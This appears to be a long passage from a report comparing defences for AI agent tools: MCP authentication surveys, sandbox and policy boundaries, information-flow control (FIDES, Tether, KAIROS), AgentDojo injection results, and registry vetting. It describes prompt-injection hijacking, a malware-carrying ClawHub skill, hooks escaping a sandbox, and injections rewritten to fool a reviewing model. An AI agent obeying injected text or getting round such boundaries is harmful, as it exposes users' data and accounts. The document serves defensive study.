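Astrix has a commercial reason to emphasize the problem, and the article promotes two of its tools. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to check how the article interprets them. For example, Skverer criticizes servers for reading 79% of API keys from environment variables, though MCP's own rules recommend this for local servers. The greater danger is that the same key may sit for years in an unprotected settings file.

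### Why these figures cannot be pooled

Padilla's and Skverer's studies measured different connections, so it is a coincidence that both found about 8% of servers using OAuth. Padilla recorded how callers log in to an MCP server, while Skverer recorded how the server logs in to the services behind it. A server could use OAuth for one connection and a fixed key for the other.

Zhou and colleagues asked the same question as Padilla about a different population, servers that required a login. This helps to explain why their share with OAuth is 30% and Padilla's is 8%. The two figures don't show that OAuth became less common between May and July.

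Adding the samples together would not give a reliable estimate of the share in any real group of servers. Skverer counted source code repositories, and the code in one repository may run on hundreds of machines or none. The same server may also appear in more than one study.

### From separate servers to one agent

Even a perfect survey of servers would not show how unevenly the tools within any one agent are protected. Suppose half of all servers require a login and half do not, and each user connects only one server to their agent. The survey would show large differences between authors, but the tools within each agent would have the same protection.

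MCP makes it easy to connect several servers to one agent, even when their safeguards differ. An office agent might connect to an accounting service that uses OAuth, a notes service with a fixed key, and an internal customer directory with no login. The agent's user may assume that all the tools are equally safe, although a different author decided who may call each server's tools and what arguments they accept.

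If users picked servers at random from those that Zhou and colleagues found, 48% of pairs would include one server that requires authentication and one that does not. Among sets of five, 91% would include both kinds. Real users do not choose at random, and few have reason to connect to a stranger's demonstration server, so the true figures could be much lower. None of the three studies recorded which servers people use together.

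Several of MCP's newer rules make it harder for one service to misuse a login meant for another. Tokens name their intended server, and credentials are tied to one authorization server. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that this matters more when a client uses many servers across different organizations. But the rules protect only tokens, so they don't help a server that doesn't require one, and they don't ensure that its author checks file paths.

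### Whether optional protection goes unused

Critics of leaving protection to authors argue that many authors will not provide it. Padilla attributes the gap in authentication more to MCP's design than to individual carelessness. The standard way to create a remote server produces one without a login, and common hosting services then give it a public address. Padilla compares this with the databases Elasticsearch and Redis, which also accepted connections without a login by default and later needed widespread repairs.

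Authentication also takes effort. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), developers who implement the protocol spend most of their integration time on authorization. An author who wants to try an idea over a weekend has an obvious reason to leave authentication out, and may later forget that the server is still running.

The critics can also point to the bugs that Ananto and colleagues found, which show that many authors do not write input checks even though they know enough to write them. Padilla adds that most authors are individuals without a process for handling security reports. Some fixed their servers within a day, while others did not respond for weeks or had abandoned the project.

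Supporters reply that the rules are new and need time to reach older servers. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 revision as more widely implemented than the November revision. Updates to the official development kits for four programming languages came out on the same day as the July 2026 revision, but an existing server changes only when its owner updates it. Features that the July revision deprecates will remain in the specification for at least twelve months.

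The dates of the studies partly support this reply, because none of the studies could measure the effect of the latest rules. Skverer published before the November 2025 revision. Zhou and colleagues published before the July 2026 revision, and Padilla's last scan took place four days before it.

Still, a lack of time to adopt changes explains poor OAuth better than it explains missing authentication. A server that uses dynamic registration may improve when its owner adopts the newer method, but a server without a login can adopt every revision so far and remain open, because none of them makes authorization compulsory. OAuth had been part of the specification for over a year when Zhou and colleagues published, and two in five servers still had no authentication.

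Rapid server turnover weakens the reply further. Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 41.6% were unreachable three days later. If most servers are short-lived, many in a survey will be new, and their authors could have followed the current rules from the start. Turnover may be lower than this figure suggests, though, because some servers probably went offline only briefly and others may have been new copies of old code.

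Changing the default could answer much of the objection and still leave the decision to authors. Padilla recommends that development kits turn on OAuth for every HTTP server unless the author turns it off. The timetable server could remain public, and local servers would be unaffected. Authors could no longer leave a server open just by forgetting to turn on OAuth. However, the default would not make them write good input checks, because those differ for each tool.

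### Measuring the same servers again

Researchers could test the reply by following a fixed group of servers for a year or more. Two separate surveys would not show why the number of open servers changed. If 40 of 100 servers are open this year and 20 of 100 next year, the owners of 20 open servers may have added authentication, or those servers may have shut down and been replaced by protected ones. Only the first explanation would show that authors improve existing servers once the rules have had time to spread.

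The July 2026 revision makes this kind of study easier because it requires servers to support a request that returns the protocol versions they accept. Researchers could record when each server adopts a new revision and whether its authentication changes at the same time. If servers tend to add a login when they update, supporters would have good evidence that time helps. If they stay open, the critics would be right that optional rules are not enough. New servers would provide another test, since their authors have no old version to maintain.

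Such a study would have to include servers that reject strangers, which Padilla's tests left out. It would also need to identify servers by more than their addresses and not count a disappearance as a repair, because a flawed server can disappear and return at another address. Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical on 21 July, nine were missing three days later. That was a smaller share than among servers in general, so the most dangerous ones may last longer.

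Researchers would also need to check what the open servers contain, since a public timetable doesn't need a login. To measure unevenness within agents, they would have to ask users for a list of the servers each agent has connected and the safeguards on each one, because no scan of the internet can provide that list.

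## The case for one boundary around all tools

Supporters of a shared boundary want protection that works even if a tool's author forgets a check or a framework's designers misjudge which tools are dangerous. They start from complete mediation, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, during startup, recovery and shutdown as well as normal use. Claude Code violated this principle when it let a project's hooks run before the user had agreed to anything.

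### Why separate checks leave gaps

If each tool contains its own check, complete mediation holds only when every author has written one. Suppose each author independently remembers the check 95% of the time. The chance that every tool has it is then about 60% for an agent with ten tools and 36% for an agent with twenty.

Saltzer and Schroeder explain why such mistakes last. People rarely attempt improper access in normal use, so a tool without a check works as expected and nobody notices the omission. They therefore recommend fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. If a shared boundary follows this principle, a tool that the owner forgot to configure doesn't work, and the owner soon finds out.

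### Enclosing the whole process

The most direct design runs the agent framework, its tools and its local MCP servers in one container or virtual machine. The owner chooses which folders to make available inside, usually just the project, and supplies only the passwords and keys the task needs. A proxy carries all network traffic and blocks destinations the owner has not approved. Every program the agent launches inherits the same limits.

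NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that these limits belong in the operating system because permission rules don't control the programs that a tool starts. Attackers use this gap to reach a restricted tool through an approved one.

NVIDIA's security testers say the system must block network connections to unapproved destinations, file writes outside the project folder, and all writes to the agent's configuration files. Claude Code's sandbox already places a limit similar to the last one on shell commands, but NVIDIA would apply that limit to everything the agent does and would not let even a user's approval override it.

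NVIDIA lists enclosing the whole program and using a virtual machine only as recommended controls. Containers share the host's kernel (the core of the operating system), which leaves the kernel exposed to the code inside them. A virtual machine avoids this, and NVIDIA describes its overhead as frequently modest compared with that of calling the model. NVIDIA also offers an enclosure, OpenShell, which it says keeps security policies out of the agent's reach.

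### One policy layer in the framework

A second design leaves the tools where they are and sends every call through one checkpoint. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a monitor records the type, tool arguments and context of each action the agent attempts. A policy engine checks this record against the rules. If the rules allow the action, the monitor releases it to the tool. Otherwise the tool never receives the call, and the agent gets a refusal message.

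The checkpoint receives the tool's name and arguments, so its rules can cover recipients and amounts as well as files and addresses. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) also rejects any unregistered tool. It ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the complete call, so changing any argument cancels the approval.

The design rests on assumptions that *Agenra* (2026) sets out for its own policy layer: the application describes each tool's effects correctly, the tools have no other effects, and every relevant action passes through the layer. Even then, the layer can enforce only the rules that someone has written.

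The assumption about tool descriptions often fails. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University (2026) give the example of a file-writing tool whose description doesn't mention that it also sends usage statistics over the network. They propose a program that analyzes each tool's code in advance and lists its possible effects. A policy engine on the user's side then checks that list against the rules before every call.

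Some answers depend on values known only when the tool runs, such as a file path. For these, the tool's developer wraps the operation in a small sandbox that receives its limits from the policy engine with each call. The analysis verifies that the developer used the sandboxes and that the tool's code cannot alter the limits. Decisions are therefore made centrally, although some enforcement happens inside the tools.

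Adam and colleagues tested their prototype on three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one. The prototype made the right decision in all six cases. A single sandbox with fixed rules around the whole tool server was right in three, no better than no protection. It blocked a user-requested change to a startup file and allowed two leaks over the network.

In this small test, the researchers replayed recorded sessions on a single server and assumed that a correct policy was available for every call. The test still shows how a fixed boundary can be too strict for one task and too loose for another.

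### Tracking where data came from

The third design labels data and bases its decisions on those labels. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early version, the ADEPT system, which gave each output file the highest classification of any input. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to agents. It gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it.

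When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any source was untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read the result. A policy engine checks each tool call before it runs. Its two main rules are that untrusted data must not have influenced a sensitive action and that outgoing data may go only to people allowed to read it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex's agent reads an email from Priya containing early sales figures and one from Marco asking about them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second, so only Alex may read a reply based on both. The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco on its own, though it could if Priya had copied him on her email.

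A simple version of this design soon becomes unusable, because one untrusted web page makes everything the agent does afterward untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable. The main model receives only the variable's name, which it can place in the body of an email without reading the text. If the task depends on what the text says, a second model without tools can read it and return, for example, only "yes" or "no", which leaves very little room for an injected instruction to reach the main model.

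Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four work environments. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and the rules off, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules on, none succeeded against either. The security thus came from the rules, while the variables helped the agent complete more tasks under them.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
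|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50%, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Stronger models should narrow this gap. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But some of the failures are deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent.

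The perfect security score also has a caveat, because the researchers labeled as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. A developer protecting a real agent would have to choose the labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its output as trusted and public. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, and it recreates the kind of gap a shared boundary is supposed to prevent. Microsoft has asked developers whether the framework should treat unlabeled tools as untrusted instead.

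Data-flow tracking can also work at the operating-system level. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each shell command on a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does and holds its network requests. It applies the file changes and sends the requests only if the policy allows them. If a script reads a secret file and then writes another file, Tether treats the second file as secret too.

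On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, but also 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. Its scope excludes attacks that break no rule about data flow and attacks that work through programs it cannot trace, such as background services. It can detect and block contact with such programs, but this also blocks legitimate uses.

### The office assistant under each design

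The invented office assistant lacks six of the 22 safeguards its owner considers necessary. The designs close different gaps.

| Missing safeguard | Enclosed process | Policy layer | Data-flow tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reader: permission rule | Gap closes if password files stay outside | Gap closes | File reader can still open secrets, but the agent cannot send them out |
| Web fetcher: screening of pages | Gap remains | Gap remains | Injected text still arrives, but cannot trigger an email |
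| Email sender: check on recipients | Gap remains | Gap closes if the owner can list recipients | Gap closes for recipients taken from untrusted text |
| Calendar: authentication | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Calendar: scan for secrets | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap closes for data labeled as secret |
| Calendar: approval | Gap remains | Gap closes | User is asked only if a call would break a rule |

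The enclosure closes one gap and raises coverage from 73% to 77%. It must allow connections to the email and calendar services, so it does nothing about misuse of either. The policy layer raises coverage to 91%, but the assistant still needs the shell's sandbox, because a script can open files without making another tool call. Data-flow tracking mostly limits the harm from a missing safeguard rather than supplying the safeguard, so a coverage figure would not describe it well.

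No design fixes the calendar server's missing authentication, because strangers can contact the server without going through the agent. Only the server's operator can keep them out.

### Telling a proper email from a harmful one

Critics object that a boundary around the process handles only files and network traffic, so it can't distinguish an ordinary email to a customer from one that leaks the customer list. Both are requests to an approved mail service. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "semantic gap" and tries to narrow it.

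KAIROS runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks everything that leaves it. It releases a request if the values that control it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It blocks requests that break an explicit rule. It holds most of the remaining requests until a second model compares them with the user's task and decides whether to release them, and the agent meanwhile continues working with provisional results. If the agent can't continue without a real result, the second model decides immediately.

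The researchers used AgentDojo to compare KAIROS with Progent and CaMeL. Progent is a policy layer whose rules a model derives from the task, and CaMeL tracks data flow. The agent used GPT-4.1.

| Defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS, refusing every doubtful request | about the same as KAIROS with review | 42.7% |
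| KAIROS, with review by a second model | 2.7% | 85.1% |

The review made the agent twice as useful without measurably reducing security. However, the researchers ran each configuration only once. AgentDojo's tools are also simulations, so an adapter gave KAIROS the name and arguments of every call. The experiment therefore tested KAIROS's policy and reviewing model, but not its ability to interpret raw network traffic at the edge of a virtual machine. Hempel and colleagues did time the real boundary, and found that it added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request.

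The second model can itself be misled. In another test, an attacker who kept rewriting the injections succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacks that worked targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

The invoice with the altered account number poses the same problem. The user wants the agent to take the number from the invoice, so a rule that treats the invoice as untrusted also stops legitimate payments. A person could compare the number with earlier invoices, but a boundary can make that comparison only if its owner has written a rule for it.

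### A single point of failure

A component that guards every tool is a valuable target for attackers. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves advise designers to minimize the mechanisms on which all users depend, because a flaw in one can harm them all. They were writing about people who share a computer, but the advice also applies to tools that share a checkpoint. The gateway in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has had security flaws.

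Supporters can answer with another of the 1975 principles, economy of mechanism. One small component is easier to inspect line by line than fifty separate tools, and people can even prove things about it. Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy engine in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved, for example, that a refused action leaves the engine's security state unchanged.

The reply is strong for the policy engine but weaker for the other components Tether relies on. An error in the operating system's kernel, the network proxy or the software that works out what a command did could let an attack through. This is a good reason to keep some checks in the tools as well.

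### Exceptions to the boundary

Few agents can work inside a closed boundary, and each exception may reopen a gap. To run Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, for example, the user must let it write to its own configuration folder. Unless the user blocks the sensitive files there, a session could add a hook that runs outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code starts. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files at launch, so the list does not cover repositories that the agent creates later.

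Traffic to the model's provider is harder to restrict because an agent that uses a hosted model cannot work without it. KAIROS records this traffic but lets all of it through, on the assumption that the provider is not helping the attacker. The attack on Claude Cowork did not need the provider's help, so a boundary also has to check whose account receives the data.

Supporters reply that a single boundary at least keeps exceptions in one place, where an owner can review them. NVIDIA recommends a company-wide list of forbidden actions that users cannot override, and a new approval each time an agent needs to go beyond its normal limits. Reusing an old approval could let a later attack through. But frequent prompts tire users, so requiring a new approval each time works only if exceptions are rare.

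### Tools on other people's machines

A local boundary cannot enclose a hosted tool, such as a provider's web search. The owner can turn off the search tool, replace it with one that runs locally, or label everything it returns as untrusted. The label would restrict the agent's next local action, but not a second hosted call that the provider runs in the same turn.

Remote MCP servers are easier to control because calls to them pass through the agent owner's framework on the way out. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels and policies to servers whose authors support neither. For each tool, someone must define the format of the results, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy. The gateway shifts much of this work from the server's author to the agent's owner.

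A shortcut is to infer the labels from a server's own description of its tools, such as whether they only read data, but this is safe only if the owner trusts the server. Adam and colleagues would instead use special hardware to confirm that a remote server runs the code they analyzed. Their analysis still wouldn't cover any database or other company's web service that the code calls.

### Comparing a shared boundary with per-tool checks

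The existing experiments do not settle whether a shared boundary is better than separate checks. Hempel and colleagues compared central defenses with each other and with defenses built into the prompt or the model. Adam and colleagues compared a fixed sandbox with their combined design. Neither study tested an agent in which each tool's author had written careful checks for it.

A fair experiment would give the same model the same tools and tasks under four conditions: no added protection, separate checks, a shared boundary, and both together. The tools would have to act on real files and services. Hempel and colleagues point out that current benchmarks present every action as a named tool call, which hides the main weakness of a boundary around the process. They also find no benchmark that builds an attack from individually legitimate steps.

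Researchers would need to report security and usefulness separately. Hempel and colleagues multiply the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail to get a single score, which is 82.8 for KAIROS and 37.9 for CaMeL. A programmer might agree with that ranking, but a bank might prefer CaMeL because far fewer attacks succeed against it. The number of approval prompts and the hours spent writing rules also matter, since owners may turn off a defense they find too tiresome.

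The most informative step in a test would be to add, halfway through, new tools written by people who had not seen the earlier ones. Supporters of a shared boundary predict that attacks will then succeed more often against separate checks, while the boundary stays as effective as before. If the boundary's owner has to write so many new rules and exceptions that the boundary develops gaps as quickly as the separate checks do, it loses its main advantage.

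## The case for admitting only vetted tools

A boundary limits what a bad tool can do, but an owner can also try to keep bad tools out. Supporters of vetting want users to install tools only from a registry whose operator reviews each tool and rejects any that fall below a minimum standard.

Few users have the skill and time to judge a tool by reading its code, and the information on its public page is a poor substitute. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the popularity of 14,353 MCP servers with the weaknesses that an automated scanner reported in their code. A server's number of GitHub stars was almost unrelated to the number of weaknesses reported. Of the most popular tenth of servers, 7.5% had a severe finding, the lowest rate of any tenth, but the rate rose and fell without a clear pattern among the rest. Neither recent maintenance nor a declared license was a useful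 guide.

A registry's staff can review a tool once for everyone who installs it. If a careful review takes five hours and 1,000 people install the tool, separate reviews would take 5,000 hours, and in practice most people would skip theirs.

A minimum standard would also narrow the gap between the best and worst tools. If each tool's author remembers a necessary check 95% of the time, the chance that all ten of an agent's tools have it is about 60%. A registry that raised the rate for each tool to 99% would raise that chance to about 90%, provided all ten tools came through the registry.

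### What registries check before and after listing

Registry operators differ widely in how much they review, and several check more before they list a tool than afterward.

| Registry and date of rules | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry (undated) | Publisher proves ownership of the name | Maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers |
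| Anthropic, remote MCP servers (November–December 2026) | Automatic scan; staff test the tools of some servers | Developer can change tools without resubmitting |
| Anthropic, plugins (December 2026) | Validation and security scan | Same checks on each new version |
| OpenAI, plugins (undated) | Automated checks and review | Automated checks on server changes; new upload for changed skills |
| ClawHub (undated) | Unclear, though listings can show a security report | Unclear |

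The official MCP Registry mainly verifies names. According to Model Context Protocol, publishers prove that they control a namespace, the first part of a server's name, through GitHub, DNS or HTTP. The registry tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and leaves closer review to package registries such as npm and to other registries that reuse its data. In 2025 Socket, a software security company, quoted a maintainer who said the team was putting off code scanning and measures against malicious tool descriptions.

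Anthropic's directory lists remote MCP servers, which it calls "connectors". As of November 2026, Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it with a "Community" label. It rejects any tool that mixes reading with writing, and any description that contains hidden instructions or interferes with Claude's use of other tools. Staff test every tool in a smaller group of connectors, which then receive a "Verified" label.

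Anthropic's Verified label for connectors now means less than it did. In June 2026, *Connector verification* defined a Verified connector as one Anthropic had reviewed "for quality and security". By November, Anthropic said the tests covered quality and compatibility, and warned that verification "isn't a security audit".

Developers can change a listed connector's tools at any time. Anthropic requires a reviewer to approve new tool names on the directory page, but not the new tools themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* stated that there was "no scheduled re-review", but its directory policy of August 2026 promised "initial and ongoing reviews". By December, the guidance for developers no longer said whether re-reviews were scheduled. It is therefore unclear how often anyone reviews a connector again.

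Later changes to a tool matter because Claude's approval prompts depend partly on labels that developers supply. A tool labeled read-only can run without a prompt for each call. If its developer then updates it to write data but leaves the label in place, Claude could run it without asking.

Anthropic reviews plugins more strictly than connectors. A plugin is a package that can combine skills, hooks and connections to MCP servers. As of 1 December 2026, Anthropic validates and scans every version of a plugin, and by default a reviewer publishes each version that passes. If a version fails, the directory keeps offering the last published one. Anthropic can check each version because a plugin's files sit in a repository that it can read, whereas a connector's code runs on the developer's own server.

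In its security report for one plugin, ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, found that the code matched the description and requested no secrets. But it also suggested that users who wanted more certainty about the plugin's origin review all of its source files, which vetting is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Weak ownership checks in six registries

Registry operators need to know who controls a tool as well as what it does. Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025 for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. Four of the registries only linked to code stored elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub.

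The indexes did not track who owned the linked accounts. GitHub makes a deleted account's name available again after 90 days, and Li and Gao found 212 listings whose owners' old names anyone could register. Another 304 listings pointed to accounts that had since changed their names. GitHub redirects visitors from the old name to the new one, but the redirect ends if someone else claims the old name and recreates the repository. In both cases, a stranger could take over a server while the registry still showed the original listing.

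Together these make up about 1% of the 52,539 listings in the four indexes. They could allow a takeover, but Li and Gao did not report that any had occurred. The researchers built a program that warns users about such links before installation. Registries could also find them by regularly checking that each link still works and still leads to the same owner.

Some owners had published their own GitHub access tokens. Li and Gao found nine among 5,659 sample configurations on one index, mcp.so, and five still worked in July 2025. An attacker could have used a working token to alter the owner's public code. Nobody at mcp.so replied to the researchers' report, but when Li and Gao repeated the search, they found only one token, which had expired.

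Similar names can also confuse users. On npm, a registry for JavaScript packages, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only by an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". Different developers maintained the packages in 80.6% of the groups. Many of these developers are probably competing in good faith, but a user could easily install the wrong package.

Li and Gao also analyzed the code and tool descriptions of servers in the four indexes and counted 833 vulnerable servers and 18 with suspicious descriptions. Both figures add up the counts from each index, so they may include the same server more than once. They also don't cover all 67,057 servers, because the analysis left out two registries and could not extract the tools of every server in the other four.

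Most of the 18 suspicious servers were demonstrations of an attack. Kraishan's scanner found no openly malicious descriptions in 14,353 servers, although it could have missed disguised ones. The most common severe weakness in Kraishan's census was exposure to the network without authentication, at about 6.8% after correcting for the scanner's errors. A reviewer would therefore need to look for carelessness at least as much as for malice. Some existing scans have a narrower purpose. Anthropic, for example, describes its scan of uploaded skills as a search for packages built to misuse the access they receive.

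### A malicious finance skill on ClawHub

Some people want tools reviewed before they are listed because some tools are malicious. Such tools may be rare, but *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes one on ClawHub, a skill called "yahoofinance". Its publisher claimed that it provided stock data and told users to install a helper program first. The program was malware, and the skill had no finance functions.

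OpenClaw installed skills without checking a signature or a hash (a digital fingerprint that changes if a file changes). It placed each skill's text in the model's context with the same authority as instructions from the agent's owner. The model could not distinguish a stranger's text from the owner's, so it could pass a skill's installation instructions on to the user as if they were legitimate.

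OpenClaw compares each command that the agent runs with a list of permitted commands and looks up whether the user has approved it. These controls did not apply here because the user ran the command personally, outside the agent. A sandbox around the agent would not have stopped the command either.

The most important missing step was to check whether the skill did what it claimed and why it needed an unrelated program. A reviewer could have noticed both problems by reading a short text file. Anthropic's directory policy, for instance, requires descriptions to match what a tool does. Scanning the skill's files for malware would probably have failed, because the attacker stored the harmful code on other sites. Checking a signature or hash would not have been enough, since the attacker was the skill's real publisher and could have signed it.

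Someone reported the skill on OpenClaw's public issue tracker. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, 28 of the 470 security advisories for OpenClaw by mid-April 2026 concerned the distribution of plugins and skills. That is about 6%, so vetting would not have addressed most of the framework's known flaws.

### How long a review stays valid

A review describes a tool as it was on the day of the review. Kraishan examined how much tools change afterward, using the official registry's records of 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of these, 8,900 had more than one published version.

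Among those 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network addresses. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed while the names and identifiers stayed the same. Some 4.2% (370 servers) had moved their remote endpoint, the address that receives an agent's calls, to a different host.

These shares are smaller across the whole registry, where about 21% of servers had changed and 1.7% had moved to another host. Many of the silent changes were new descriptions, which may only have improved the wording. Kraishan also expects that most of the moves were routine. But a user's software receives no notice of a move, and neither the registry nor the user can tell a change of hosting company from a takeover.

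Silent changes may still be a useful warning sign. Servers with such changes had almost three times the odds of a severe finding in the scan. Kraishan suggests that careless development may explain both, and does not claim that one causes the other.

The registry's records also omit a server's tool definitions, which matter most to an agent. A developer can therefore change what a tool does without the change appearing in the registry.

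#### Choosing which servers to check again

If most changes came from a few predictable servers, reviewers could concentrate on those. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this with 120 snapshots of the official registry, taken over 89 days between April and July 2026.

Three-quarters of the servers never changed their registry entries, and the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. Even so, concentrating on the servers with the most past changes would have missed most of those whose descriptions changed later. When Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and selected the top 5%, the selection included only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. With new servers counted as well, the share fell to about 10%.

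The ranking failed because its data soon covered too few of the servers that changed. Servers whose descriptions had changed before were more likely to change again (13.8%, compared with 2.8% for other servers). But only about 5% of servers had any such history, and roughly half of the later changes were on servers that did not exist when Bharti made the ranking.

Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, which would have meant about 39 checks a day. A periodic review of the whole registry would cover the rest, and would require about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly. Both workloads are practical for software but not for human reviewers.

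Bharti runs a commercial scanner, mcpindex.ai, and could profit if registries checked their listings more often. But the main results do not depend on that scanner, and Bharti has released the data and code behind them. The study also reports an unflattering result for the scanner. About 4% of its current verdicts referred to descriptions that were no longer published, and half of those verdicts were already out of date when it issued them.

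The greater limitation is that Bharti did not examine the tools themselves. The study relied on registry entries, whose descriptions have at most 100 characters. If every tool on a server were replaced but its registry entry stayed the same, the study would count the server as unchanged.

### Pinning, signing and review after changes

One way to make a review last longer is to pin the tool, so that the user's software accepts only the exact version the user chose. This works well for skills and local MCP servers, because the files on the user's computer stay as the reviewer saw them. Without pinning, some common configurations download the newest version of a server each time it starts. However, a pinned tool does not receive security fixes until the user accepts a new version.

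Pinning is much weaker for remote servers. A user can pin the address, but the developer can still change the program behind it. Red Hat (2026) points out that such a change needs no new commit in the plugin's repository, so it isn't reviewed. Kraishan recommends that client software at least remember the host and ask for consent again if the host changes. Anthropic's directory already does something similar. If a listing moves to a new endpoint, existing users stay on the old one until they remove the connector and add it again.

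Signing lets software confirm who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. It could prevent many of the takeovers that worried Li and Gao, because someone who claimed an abandoned GitHub name would not have the original owner's key. The user's software would have to remember that key and reject files signed with any other. But a signature is no evidence that the publisher is honest or competent.

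Reviewing a tool after every change fits the problem best, and Anthropic's rules for plugins show that a registry can do it. But under this method, one failed security scan blocks all later versions, including fixes, until a reviewer clears the plugin.

A registry can review only what a remote server exposes. OpenAI automatically picks up changes to a plugin's MCP server and publishes eligible ones after automated checks. A reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, described a stricter arrangement that locked the tool list at submission. Calls still went to the developer's live server, so the developer could change how a tool worked without changing the list.

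### Costs to openness and small developers

Few organizations would have the staff to both list almost every tool and review each one closely. If each review took five hours, reviewing all 21,643 servers in the official registry once would take 54 people a year. According to Anthropic's *Observability for developers building connectors*, the company's directory has over 300 third-party connectors. Reviewing those at the same rate would take less than one person-year.

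Entry rules also favor developers with time and money. Anthropic charges no fee for a listing and offers nobody a faster review, but it accepts submissions only from accounts on a paid plan. Developers must also supply documentation, a support contact, three working examples and a test account with sample data. A company can produce these in an afternoon, but a volunteer may decide that a small tool isn't worth the effort. For technical reasons, OpenAI does not accept plugins with MCP servers from projects that keep their data in the EU.

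Uncertainty about the review process can delay improvements. In *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer wanted to adopt a newer type of connection but feared the update would break the published app.

A company that controls a directory also decides what people can easily find. Anthropic excludes tools that transfer money, which is a reasonable precaution, but it also reserves the right to remove any software at any time for any reason. Plugin developers can appeal each decision once. Anthropic hears the appeal itself, and it may sell products that compete with the plugin.

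These drawbacks are smaller when a listing is optional. Claude's users can add any remote server by its address without a review, so a developer whom Anthropic rejects can still reach them. But this also weakens the minimum standard, because the same agent can use both reviewed and unreviewed servers.

A registry also doesn't review the tools that an owner's developers write themselves. In the invented office assistant, only the calendar comes from an outside MCP server. A registry that required authentication would close a gap in the calendar that none of the shared boundaries could, raising coverage from 73% to 77%, but the file reader, web fetcher and email sender would keep their gaps.

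An organization can set a stricter standard for its own staff without closing the public registries. On Claude's Team plan, members who lack permission to enable a directory connector must ask an owner of the organization's account to do it. The owner then has to judge the tool from little more than the registry's label and the developer's reputation.

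## Why a check reaches one tool and misses another

Each of the four views depends on an explanation of why protection is uneven. The difference may be harmless if developers leave out a check because the tool carries little risk, but the case for a shared boundary or a stricter registry is stronger if they leave it out because they work separately or forget. Security patches are good evidence of the reason because they show which check was missing and often whether a neighboring tool already had it.

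Leaving aside deliberately malicious tools, such as the finance skill on ClawHub, documented cases suggest four causes:

- Developers have no shared code for a check, so each of them writes it separately.
- A tool skips a check that its neighbors go through.
- A developer exposes a helper function to the model by mistake.
- A repair closes only the path that someone reported.

### Separately written checks in OpenClaw

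OpenClaw lets people instruct an agent through messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. Each service has its own adapter, which receives messages and decides whether the sender may use the agent. Accepted messages go to the gateway, the central program that connects OpenClaw's parts and checks who may control them.

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted OpenClaw's 470 security advisories (notices of flaws) by the component at fault and the type of attack, and compared the code before and after selected patches. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories between 31 January and 16 February 2026. Another 150 followed by the end of February, and 247 more by 15 April.

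| Component | February sample | Full set in April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Messaging adapters | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Rules for approving commands | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch, including file and browser tools | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
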